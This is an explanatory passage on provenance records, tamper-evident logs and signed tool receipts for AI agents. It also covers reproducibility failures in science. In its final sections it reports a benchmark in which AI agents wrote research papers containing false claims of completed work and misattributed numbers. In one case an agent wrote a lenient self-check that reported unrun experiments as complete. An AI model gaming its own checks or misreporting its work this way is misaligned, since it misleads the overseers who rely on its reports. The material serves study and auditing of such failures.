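The formula also assumes that a lost label never comes back, which is true only if each agent copies from the one before. If the software keeps the label in a central record and every agent reads it from there, a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. With a 97% chance per step, the final report would then have a 97% chance of including the label, however many steps came before. This requires the claim to keep an identifier when agents rewrite it, because software can't look up the source of a sentence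 that says only "station C is at 55".

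## Scientific provenance standards and records for agents

A central record of sources helps the water authority only if its software can read it, and later an auditor's software can too. Researchers who exchange data have had to agree on common formats for the same reason, and several provenance systems for agents build on these formats.

### The W3C PROV model

PROV describes a thing's history using three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a sensor reading, a file or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. In PROV, an agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity or entity, including a running program.

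Most records connect them with four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | In the nitrate run |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | Averaging used the reading from station A |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | Averaging produced the mean of 49 |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity is a transformation or update of another, or builds on it | The 49 builds on the 44, 48 and 55 |
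| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The nitrate agent is responsible for the forecast |

W3C also provides PROV-N, a notation for human readers. The listing below shows the run in PROV-N and adds one relation, wasStartedBy, to record that the error triggered the search for last month's value. Names beginning with "ex:" are specific to the example.

```
entity(readA, [ex:value="44"])
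entity(readB, [ex:value="48"])
entity(lastC, [ex:value="55"])
entity(errorC)
entity(mean, [ex:value="49"])
entity(forecast, [ex:value="51"])
activity(lookup)
activity(average)
activity(predict)
agent(nitrateAgent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

wasStartedBy(lookup, errorC, -, -)
used(lookup, lastC)
used(average, readA)
used(average, readB)
used(average, lastC)
wasGeneratedBy(mean, average)
wasDerivedFrom(mean, readA)
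wasDerivedFrom(mean, readB)
wasDerivedFrom(mean, lastC)
used(predict, mean)
wasGeneratedBy(forecast, predict)
wasDerivedFrom(forecast, mean)
wasAttributedTo(forecast, nitrateAgent)
```

A program can start at the forecast and follow the links back to the three values. To produce such a graph, the agent's software has to give every value and step an identifier and record the links during the run.

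PROV has separate `used` and `wasDerivedFrom` relations because an activity can use something that doesn't affect its result. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The standard doesn't specify how to decide whether one entity affected another. This is easy to decide when the result is an average, but for the agent's final message someone would have to run the counterfactual test.

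Because an entity has "fixed aspects", one thing may count as two entities at different times. W3C gives the example of a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge. Nitrate at station C last month and nitrate there today are also two entities, but the graph above treats them as one by feeding last month's value straight into the average. A more careful record would add an entity for today's value, mark it as derived from last month's and attribute it to the agent. An auditor could then see that the agent had carried the 55 forward.

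### What PROV cannot express

Even the more careful graph would not show that today's 55 is only an assumption. PROV allows extensions, so a developer could add an attribute such as ex:kind="assumption", but software from another organisation would not be able to interpret it.

PROV also has no relation for one entity supporting or contradicting another. Wang and colleagues compared their nine relations with PROV's and found that only these two lack any counterpart. The graph would therefore have the same links if the agent reported the mean as 4.9. It could also include a new reading of 43 from station C, but it couldn't show that this reading contradicts the 55.

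The closest relation is wasInvalidatedBy, which W3C illustrates with a Picasso destroyed in a plane crash and a drinks offer that ends with happy hour. Last month's record, by contrast, still exists and is still right about last month, but nobody should use it as today's value.

Bundles in PROV help with uncertain sources. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity, so it can have provenance of its own. A developer could use one bundle for the links that the software logged and another for the links that the language model declared, attributing the first to the software and the second to the model.

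### Research packages and calibration chains

A PROV graph can refer to files that nobody kept. RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with a description of them. A crate is a folder that contains a file named ro-crate-metadata.json, which lists the folder's contents. This file uses a machine-readable vocabulary to describe each item, the people who worked on it and its links to other files.

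Workflow Run RO-Crate is a set of three profiles for describing computations. Process Run Crate describes runs of individual tools, with their inputs and outputs. Workflow Run Crate adds the workflow that set the order of the steps, and Provenance Run Crate adds a record of each step. An agent decides its steps as it goes, so Process Run Crate suits it best, with one entry for each tool call. The agent's software would also have to save what each tool returned, including the reply a database gave at the time.

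Unlike either format, metrology, the science of measurement, requires people to state how uncertain a value is. A measurement is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, such as a national standard, and each calibration contributes to the measurement's stated uncertainty.

Suppose the water authority buys a certified nitrate solution with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mg/L. Preparing a working solution from it adds 1.0, and calibrating a sensor with the working solution adds another 1.0. Independent uncertainties combine through their squares:

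√(0.5² + 1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.5 mg/L

The reading at station B is therefore 48 with a standard uncertainty of 1.5. For station C the chain ends last month, and no calibration covers the time since. The agent would have to estimate that part from the station's history. If values a month apart typically differ by 4 mg/L, and the authority used the same working solution for all three sensors, the uncertainty of the mean is

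√(0.5² + 1.0² + (1.0² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 4²) ÷ 9) ≈ 1.8 mg/L

The errors of the two solutions affect all three sensors alike, so averaging doesn't reduce them. If the errors follow a normal curve and the forecasting model adds no error, a forecast of 51 means there is about a 71% chance that the actual value will be above the limit. An agent that treated the 55 as a reading from today would leave out the 4² and get 79%.

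To do this, an agent needs each sensor's calibration record and tools that carry uncertainties through every calculation. A database that returns only "48" does not provide enough information.

### PROV-AGENT

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States is developing a workflow in which an agent helps control a metal 3D printer. To trace the agent's decisions, *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for prompts, responses, tool runs and calls to a language model.

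In their model, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and tool runs and language model calls are activities. Each call uses a prompt and a description of the language model with its settings, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent. If a tool relied on a language model, a wasInformedBy link connects the tool run to the call. This link would expose semantic laundering, because an auditor who looked up the "hydrology expert" tool would see that its answer came from a language model and not from observations of the river.

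Flowcept, an open-source system, captures inputs, outputs and prompts while a workflow runs and merges them with the records of non-AI tasks in one database. To set it up, a developer adds one line of code to each tool and wraps the language model in a recording layer.

The printer builds a part layer by layer. After each layer, sensor data go to a supercomputer, where a physics model simulates the options for the layers ahead and an analysis program scores them. The agent, which uses GPT-4o, chooses an option based on the scores and its own earlier decisions. A print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect many later ones.

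The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated five queries on a workflow that imitates this one. The queries trace a decision back to the first input, list the options and reasoning for one layer, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's later effects, and find where an error began. The demonstration shows that the graph contains the necessary links, but not how quickly or reliably an engineer could use it to find a real fault.

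The graph also cannot fully answer two of the queries. The "reasoning" it returns for a layer is the language model's own response, which is a declared record. The query for later effects follows every link forward. Because each decision is an input to the next, this query returns all the remaining layers, whether or not the decision changed them.

### A separate record for each claim

PROV-AGENT records the response that contains a claim but not the claim itself. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving every important claim its own entry, alongside drafts, datasets and code. Their format keeps four kinds of information apart:

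- **Derivation:** which earlier items an item came from.
- **Evidence:** which items a claim relies on, down to the table row and the value read from it.
- **Evaluation:** who or what judged the item, with which version of the test, and the verdict.
- **Steering:** which human instructions or other outside interventions changed the run.

In their worked example, an agent's draft credits a new method with raising accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, although the log of the experiment records less improvement than that, or none at all. The trace contains an entry for the log and one for the draft. An extraction step takes the claim from the draft and links it to the relevant row of the log. A numeric checker then compares the two figures and labels the claim "unsupported", recording both values. A reviewer can search for all unsupported claims and find this one without reading the thousands of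 calls in the run.

The checker exists only in the example. Yin and colleagues propose a format but report no implementation or test. They suggest comparing how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without such traces. They say the hardest open question is deciding which items deserve an entry.

In the nitrate run, the claim "station C is at 55 today" would link to last month's entry in the database, and a numeric checker would pass it because both figures are 55. The checker would need to compare the dates too. The format also has no built-in status for assumptions, but its rule that every final claim must have linked evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" mark would at least prevent the agent from leaving a claim's status unstated.

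Converting records to older formats doesn't preserve all four kinds of information. Derivations translate easily into PROV, but Yin and colleagues warn that evidence links, checker versions and steering need explicit fields or separate files.

### Sharing a session

Records can also become misleading after someone revises a result. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a workbench for AI-assisted research that exports a session as one package containing the conversation, the computations, every version of each result, the reviews and RO-Crate metadata. Each review finding is linked to a particular version of a result.

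The developers tested this with a small regression problem. The first version of the summary contained a deliberate error, a mean of 8 instead of 7. An automatic reviewer rejected it, the agent corrected it, and the reviewer approved the correction. The developers then changed the summary again without a review. The plan also mentioned a statistical test that nobody ran.

After export and import, the rejection still belonged to the first version and the approval to the second, and the third still had no review. The test that had not been run was still recorded as a plan. All 138 comparisons for each export and all 146 for each import matched the original session. The developers also made a package without one unused note, and the recipient's copy listed the note as deliberately left out. They tested a single short session and imported it into the same installation that had produced it.

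They also put the same material in an ordinary, well-documented folder. An inspector could find evidence for all seven test questions in both the folder and the package. The special format is therefore mainly useful for software that has to import the records, while a person with a few files may need only a careful index. Neither version included explicit links from input files to results, because the workbench had not stored them, so a reader had to work them out from the code.

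### Asking for a reason before each command

These systems capture why the agent chose a step only through what the language model writes. Software can require the agent to record its reasons by refusing any command without a declared type and a reason. The agent must declare the type because the command alone doesn't reveal it. For example, the same query to station B might be a first look at the river or a check on a finished forecast.

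The software can compare the declaration with the command and reject a mismatch, such as a "read-only" step that deletes a file. The agent also has to state its reason before it sees the result, so it cannot adjust the reason to fit the outcome. In the nitrate run, the request for last month's value would have to include a reason such as "station C is offline, so I will use its last value", which records the assumption when the agent makes it.

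The reason is still only a declaration, and writing one for every command takes time and tokens. But a reviewer can see the stated intention next to the action and notice when they don't match.

### Protecting the record

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the record since the run. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs, which whoever runs the system can edit, from tamper-evident logs, which reveal changes, and attested records, which carry a guarantee from a party the reader trusts. They found neither protection in the descriptions of the agent tracing systems they surveyed.

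The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data change. Each entry's code covers its own content and the code of the entry before it:

code of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working example that includes a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. If someone changed 55 to 45 in an old entry, that entry's code would no longer match.

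But the operator could change the entry and recalculate every later code. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that the operator runs still requires trust in the operator. It proposes publishing the codes on a blockchain and keeping the sensitive records elsewhere. *NovaFabric* (2026) has independent witnesses sign the state of the log at intervals, which also makes it hard for the operator to show different versions to different readers. The water authority could get much of the same protection by sending the latest code to a regulator every day.

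Signatures can also show that a tool call took place. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. This program signs a receipt for each call, using a key that neither the agent nor the tools can access. It classifies calls as successful, failed, rejected by the tool before running, or interrupted by a tool crash, and it classified all 40 test calls correctly. A linked memory store accepts only signed entries and blocked all 100 unauthorised ones, half of which were the language model's own statements.

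The protection works only if the agent has no other route to its tools. Maxwell also warns that a faulty tool can produce a validly signed false receipt. If the water authority's database returned an imputed 46 for station C, the receipt would prove that the database returned 46 but nothing about the river. Signed responses from language model services have the same limit. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for such signatures, states that they link a request to an output but don't prove that the output is true or show which weights produced it.

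### Cost and privacy

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, measured a delay of about 12 milliseconds per response for creating and checking tool receipts. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a particular language model computed a particular output, take minutes per query. Such a proof would also be valid for a false statement, as long as the model had computed it correctly.

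False alarms can be a bigger problem. Maxwell's system includes a small classifier that looks for claims of completed actions without a matching receipt. On 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound reports. Seven of those 13 honestly reported that the agent had tried something and failed, as a user would want. If one report in 20 contained a false claim, only about 12% of alarms would be justified at these rates.

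Detailed records also contain private documents, passwords and personal data. Deleting this material protects privacy but can remove what an auditor needs to check. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the structure of a trace (its items, links and order) without disclosing the contents. Yin and colleagues would likewise let an operator hide the content of an entry but not the fact that the entry existed.

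Publishing the hash of a hidden value can reveal the value if there are few possibilities. A nitrate reading in whole numbers has perhaps a hundred plausible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The software therefore has to append a long random number to each value before hashing it and keep that number secret until an auditor needs it.

### A pipeline for the nitrate agent

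Basu's system, NabaOS, comes closest to what the nitrate agent needs. The software signs a receipt for every tool call and extracts key facts from the result. The language model then labels each claim in its answer as direct tool output, inference, comparison, outside testimony, absence of results or ungrounded, and cites the receipt it relies on. A checker compares the labels with the receipts.

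Basu tested this on 1,200 answers with inserted errors and 600 without. The system detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It caught 82.3% of the inferences presented as tool output. This result depends partly on the language model labeling its claims correctly, and real errors may be harder to detect than inserted ones. For inferences, the checker confirms only that the premises exist, not that the conclusion follows from them.

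NabaOS also has no label for assumptions. The 55 for station C would match its receipt and pass as direct tool output. A pipeline for the water authority would therefore need some changes.

A separate program forwards every tool call and signs a receipt for it, as in Maxwell's system. It gives each value an identifier and stores the time of measurement, the sensor's uncertainty and whether the value is measured or estimated. The averaging tool and the forecasting model accept only identifiers, so the program can record every derivation in PROV form.

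This approach is limited because the program can store only what the database supplies. If the database doesn't mark its estimates, the program should label the database's values "origin unknown" instead of treating them as observations. Restricting the tools to identifiers also makes the agent less flexible. Developers could let the agent calculate freely while it explores the data, but allow only figures from the recorded tools into the final report.

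**What the language model declares.** When the averaging tool receives values from different dates, it stops and asks the agent to confirm the assumption and give a reason. The entry for the 55 would then look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 55 mg/L | Database |
| Time of measurement | Last month | Database |
| Use | Today's value for station C | Averaging tool |
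| Kind | Assumption | Averaging tool, from the dates |
| Reason | Station C is offline and nitrate changes slowly here | Language model |
| Standard uncertainty | 1.5 for the reading and 4 for the month since | Calibration record and station history |
| Effect of withdrawing it | Forecast falls from 51 to 48, below the limit | Recalculation |

The language model may learn to enter a stock phrase as its reason. This would not affect the label, because the software sets it from the dates. A harder objection to answer is that such rules catch only the assumptions that developers foresaw. For example, the forecast also assumes that three stations are enough to represent the river, which can't be checked from the dates.

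The language model writes the final report with identifiers in place of figures. The software then inserts each value with a phrase such as "assumed unchanged since last month", because Kwon found that stating doubt in the sentence worked better than adding a tag. The model also names the entries behind each sentence, as in TRACER, but it can cite assumptions as well as tool calls. This design prevents wrong figures, but the model could still write something misleading around them, such as "nitrate will certainly exceed the limit".

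Afterwards, the software checks that every identifier exists and recalculates the forecast several times, leaving out one assumption each time. Leaving out station C reverses the conclusion, so the report must give both 48 and 51 before it can go to the authority. Testing assumptions one at a time can miss two that matter only together, but testing every combination may take too long if the simulation is slow.

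A second language model then compares the wording of each sentence with the entries it is based on. The software stores the result, with the model's version, as an evaluation and never as an observation. This model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the report. Even if it had the error rates from Basu's test and one report in 20 were faulty, only about 54% of the flagged reports would contain an error, so a person at the authority should check each flagged report before sending it back.

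Finally, the software adds the whole record to a hash chain and sends the latest hash to the regulator. The regulator can then detect later changes to the record, but not queries the agent made through a route the software doesn't monitor.

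## Reproducibility failures in science and in papers written by agents

With an unaltered record of the nitrate run, the regulator could see how the agent reached 51 mg/L, but the analysis could still be wrong. Published research has the same problem, and people have often found its errors only when they tried to repeat the work. Similar errors have appeared in recent tests in which agents write whole research papers.

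### Reproducible, replicable and traceable results

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability, terms that different fields define in conflicting ways. A result is reproducible if repeating the analysis with the same data, code, methods and conditions gives consistent computational results. It is replicable if separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results.

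The nitrate forecast is reproducible if someone can feed the saved values of 44, 48 and 55 into the same tools and get 51. It is replicable if another laboratory takes its own samples and gets a similar forecast. The National Academies expect almost exact agreement from many reproductions. They treat replication as a matter of degree because an unknown source of variation can make two sound studies differ.

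Provenance is separate from reproducibility. The calculation gives 51 every time, so a successful reproduction would not reveal that the 55 was a month old. A complete provenance record would reveal it, but a recorded step can still be wrong. If the agent had divided the sum of the three readings by two, the record would contain that wrong division.

Provenance also helps when a step cannot be reproduced exactly, such as a language model call or a live sensor reading. For such steps, the National Academies recommend sharing intermediate results and outputs as well as inputs.

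### Swapped labels in cancer research

In 2006, researchers at Duke University published a method for predicting which cancer drugs would help a patient. They chose the laboratory-grown cancer cell lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work, and at least one clinical trial was using the approach to choose patients' treatment.

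Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, tried to recompute the results from public data. The published descriptions of the methods were too incomplete to follow, so they inferred the methods from the raw data and the reported results, an approach they call "forensic bioinformatics".

The test data for one drug, doxorubicin, contained 122 samples, only 84 of them distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The Duke team issued a correction with a new list of 95 samples, but it had 15 duplicates, six of which carried both labels. The team had also labeled at least 29 samples as resistant that would have been sensitive by the standards of the study they came from.

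For another drug, cisplatin, the published list of 45 genes was off by one row. The listed genes did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones, but the two groups separated clearly when Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table. The Duke team's own software then reproduced the published figure exactly. This match showed that the published list named the wrong genes, so reproducing the figure did not confirm the finding.

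The shift explained 41 of the 45 genes. The other four were the ones the Duke team had singled out as interesting, including two that made the result biologically plausible. The chip used in the experiment does not measure two of the four genes, so those two must have come from somewhere else.

For a third drug, temozolomide, the published figure was identical to the one for cisplatin. It showed a real result, but for a different drug and a different set of cells.

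These errors changed conclusions. In one breast-cancer study, the published predictions for the best-performing drug scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction scored 0.348. For pemetrexed, a drug in the clinical trial, the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed, so a working predictor would have recommended the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the whole method without the errors, it predicted no better than chance.

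*Cell Lines, Chemotherapy Response, and the Need for Reproducible Research* (Coombes) describes the problem as errors in "data provenance and analysis". Many arose because the data had become separated from their labels. For example, a spreadsheet column of 0s and 1s does not show which number means "sensitive", and sorting one column without the others can attach labels to the wrong rows.

Their own group now writes most reports as documents that contain both text and analysis code, so anyone can rerun them and get the same numbers. Each report lists the software versions and the location of the raw data. The group also keeps row and column names attached to the data through every step.

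### Rerunning published notebooks

Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, explanation and results in one document, are now common. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tried to rerun such notebooks automatically.

| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Written in the Python language | 22,578 |
| Selected for a rerun | 15,817 |
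| Required software installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the original | 879 |

Only 8.5% of the notebooks that could be started gave the original results. Most of the rest stopped with an error. Roughly 70% of these errors were caused by software that was missing or would not load, and about 14% by a missing data file.

Other studies found similar rates. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites a survey of notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub in which about 24% ran and 4% gave the same results. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), researchers checked 19 scientific notebooks by hand and could fully reproduce two. Of the 15 notebooks that clearly failed, 11 lacked data files.

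A rerun can fail even when the original result was right. *Reproducibility and Replicability* (Allison, 2019) lists flawed attempts to reproduce other people's results, poor record-keeping and obsolete files among the causes of failure. An automatic rerun also stops when a file is missing, whereas a person might find the file or write to the author.

In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) ran 443 notebooks in containers, which are isolated environments with their own software. Their program used each notebook's code to work out which packages it needed. This fixed 66.7% of the earlier failures caused by missing software, but the outputs of 53.7% of the notebooks still matched the originals poorly. Some of these notebooks contained other errors, and some used random numbers. Every container also used the same version of Python, which may have broken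 some older notebooks.

Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) are more optimistic in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* They found that 81.5% of 42,546 popular notebooks failed when run without changes, but they consider only about a fifth of those failures beyond repair. The other notebooks needed something that the original author probably had, such as an input file.

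To repair notebooks with missing data files, the researchers had a language model invent files in the right format. One notebook for classifying data had stopped at its second step because a file of advertising data was missing, and with an invented file all 24 steps ran. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to see whether the code works. But the same repair would be dangerous in an agent that checks results, because if the agent reported that the analysis "ran successfully", a reader could think it had confirmed the original result.

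Nguyen and colleagues also describe a notebook with valid results from a function that appears nowhere in it. The author had probably defined the function, run it and later deleted the definition, while the program kept the function in memory. Similarly, compaction can remove a tool result from an agent's context but keep a figure that came from it.

### Agents attempt 15 open research problems

Agents can now produce both the analysis and the paper that describes it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nine of the strongest agents available in August 2026. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to published or recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nobody had published these follow-ups, so there were no right answers to compare the agents' results with.

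Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. It had no time limit, and the researchers restarted it up to five times if it stopped before finishing. It then submitted a paper with its code, logs and result files.

The scientists also helped to write the rubric, a list of criteria that a submission either passes or fails. There are three conditions:

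- **Integrity:** the paper matches the work. For example, its numbers come from recorded results and the method it describes is the one in the code.
- **Completeness:** the required files and records are there.
- **Sufficiency:** the study meets the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

A submission meets a condition only if it passes all of that condition's criteria. The task description gives all the requirements in advance, so hidden rules did not cause the agents' failures.

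None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. Only 21 met the integrity condition, one was complete, and none met the scientists' standard.

| Language model | Met the integrity condition (of 15) | Passed at least 90% of integrity criteria (of 15) | Average share of integrity criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
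| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the results look worse than the scores on individual criteria. Each submission had to meet about 18 integrity criteria, and an agent with a 95% chance of passing each one independently would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time. The rule doesn't explain the poor results of the bottom six agents, though. They failed a third or more of the criteria and never reached 90% on any paper.

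The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Many submissions had more than one. Only two presented hard-coded values (numbers typed into the program) as computed results.

Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the list in the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never started four of the runs it had planned.

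### The judge was also a contestant

GPT-6-Astra ranked first, but it also judged every submission, including its own. Lee and colleagues chose it as the judge because its verdicts were more stable than those of Claude Opus 5.5. When each model judged the same 52 submissions four times, Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% for Claude. In the main results, a submission passed a criterion if Astra judged that it had met it at least three times out of four.

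Stable verdicts can still be biased, so the researchers also compared them with the scientists' opinions. The scientists read anonymous papers by three of the agents and commented on whether each had achieved its goal. Astra's verdicts agreed with all 41 of their criticisms on this point, but with only about 64% of criticisms of a paper's scientific quality and impact.

This comparison leaves the integrity results largely untested. The scientists were not asked whether the numbers in a paper matched the logs. None of the papers came from Astra, so the scientists' answers can't show whether Astra favoured itself.

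*Beyond fabrication* reports a more direct test on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra passed 6. Claude passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Criteria failed, according to Astra | Criteria failed, according to Claude |
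|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, and Claude, Anthropic's model, found the fewest faults in OpenAI's papers, so self-preference alone is unlikely to explain Astra's first place. Compared with Astra's verdicts, Claude's were most lenient for Anthropic's agents, but with 30 submissions this difference could easily be chance.

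The study attributes the disagreements to real differences in judgment, because each judge was consistent when it graded the same submission again. But Claude graded only four of the 30 submissions more than once. In the larger test by Lee and colleagues, Claude's four verdicts on integrity all agreed for only 69% of submissions, so some of the extra passes may be noise. It is safest to read "114 of 135 failed" as Astra's judgment, since another judge could fail noticeably fewer submissions.

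### Where the unsupported numbers came from

*Beyond fabrication* searched the agent's own result files for 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, because a failed criterion does not show whether the agent invented a number or copied the wrong one.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
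| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they were somewhere in the agent's files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated this share at 81%.

Some agents reported a standard deviation as if it were an average, or the result of a single run as the average of three. One paper gave 0.9992 as the accuracy of its new method, but that value belonged to the older method used for comparison. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the matching entry recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

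Two people independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%. That figure includes four labels that the first annotator changed after checking them against the written rules. Both annotators were on the research team, but neither could see the automatic checker's decisions. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 75% of the labels stayed the same, so it is not always clear whether a number is "traceable" or "wrong source".

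### A checker that looks for the right source

Yin and colleagues proposed checking a paper's numbers against the experiment logs but did not build a checker. *Beyond fabrication* describes one that works on ordinary result files without a language model. It checks each number in three steps.

**Value matching.** The checker searches the files for values that round to the reported number. If the paper gives *d* decimal places, a value *u* matches a reported value *v* when

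|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A reported 0.8749 therefore matches a stored 0.87487. Percentages also match the equivalent fractions.

**Context score.** The checker compares the words near the number in the paper with the words attached to the matching entry, such as its label and file name. If *C* is the set of words in the paper and *E* the set for the entry, the score is

*s* = (words in both *C* and *E*) ÷ (√(words in *C* or *E*) × √(words in *C*))

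Suppose the passage has nine distinct words, the entry has four, and they share three. Together they contain ten distinct words, so the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The entry needs a score of at least 0.12.

**Decoy test.** The checker changes the last digits of the number to create up to ten false values, and scores each the same way as the real value. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If any decoy scores as high as the real value, the match could easily be a coincidence, so the checker does not certify it.

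In one paper, an agent wrote that a measure of entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. The value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker rejected the number. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

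The next table compares the steps on the 211 numbers that were real claims. The last column gives the share of decoys (values constructed to be wrong) that each rule would accept.

| Rule | Accepted | Accepted and traceable | Share traceable | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching only | 208 | 158 | 76% | 87.4% |
| With the context score | 103 | 95 | 92% | 18.9% |
| With the context score and the decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 1.3% |

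Value matching alone is nearly useless, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. The context score removes most misattributed numbers. The decoy test did not improve the results on the labelled claims, but it would matter if an agent invented a value close to a real one.

The researchers estimate that the checker certifies only 23% of all claims, after correcting for the many certified claims they deliberately included in the labelled sample. Of the 126 claims it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be wrong.

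A certified number can still be misleading if the experiment behind it was flawed, or if the agent ran many experiments and reported the best one. The study cites October 2026 research by Epoch AI in which agents reported the best of many experiments and barely disclosed that they had done so.

The checker would also need changes before it could help the water authority. It ignores whole numbers, because most of them are counts or years, so it would skip every figure in the nitrate report. Like the checker that Yin and colleagues sketched, it also does not compare dates, so even if the figures were decimals, it could accept last month's reading as today's.

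### Comparing the checker with a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the information the annotators had used: the passage from the paper, the labelling guide and the three best-matching entries. They compared the two methods on 129 claims they had not used to tune either one.

| Method | Accepted | Accepted and traceable | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
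| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Both agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

When either method accepted a claim, it was right 89% of the time. Claude found far more of the traceable claims, but on the full set of 211 it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with 7 for the checker. All 19 were misattributed numbers, so Claude was weakest on the most common error.

*Beyond fabrication* therefore recommends having the checker certify the claims it can and a language model sort the rest for human review. Of the claims that the checker had not certified but Claude called traceable, 80% were traceable. But Claude saw only the entries that the checker had found, so it could not have recovered a source that the search had missed.

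### Differences between agents

The team then ran the checker on the 99 papers that it could process and that contained claims. These papers had 14,577 claims in total. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

The study treats this gap as a real difference in how traceable the numbers are, mainly because the checker found about half of the traceable labelled claims both for Sol and for the other agents. But the researchers had drawn about 40% of each paper's labelled claims from those that the checker certified, which would have made these rates similar anyway.

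The checker finds only about a third of traceable claims overall, so it must find a much larger share in Astra's papers to certify 76% of their numbers. Part of the gap may reflect how clearly the agents label their result files. Clear labels are useful, but an agent that labels its files poorly may still report the right numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5's results are the hardest to interpret. In the papers that the checker covered, Astra passed Opus 5.5 on about 93% of the integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of the model's numbers. Astra checked the sources of only a few important numbers per paper. Opus 5.5 may have reported those correctly and been less careful with the rest, or the checker may have missed many good sources. The researchers read 14 of the model's uncertified claims and found examples of both problems.

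### Whether "fabrication" is the right word

The integrity condition is meant to exclude fabrication, and Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed it as "not honest". *Beyond fabrication* argues that the typical failure is misattribution, in which an agent runs the experiments, saves the results and then reports some of them as the answer to a different question.

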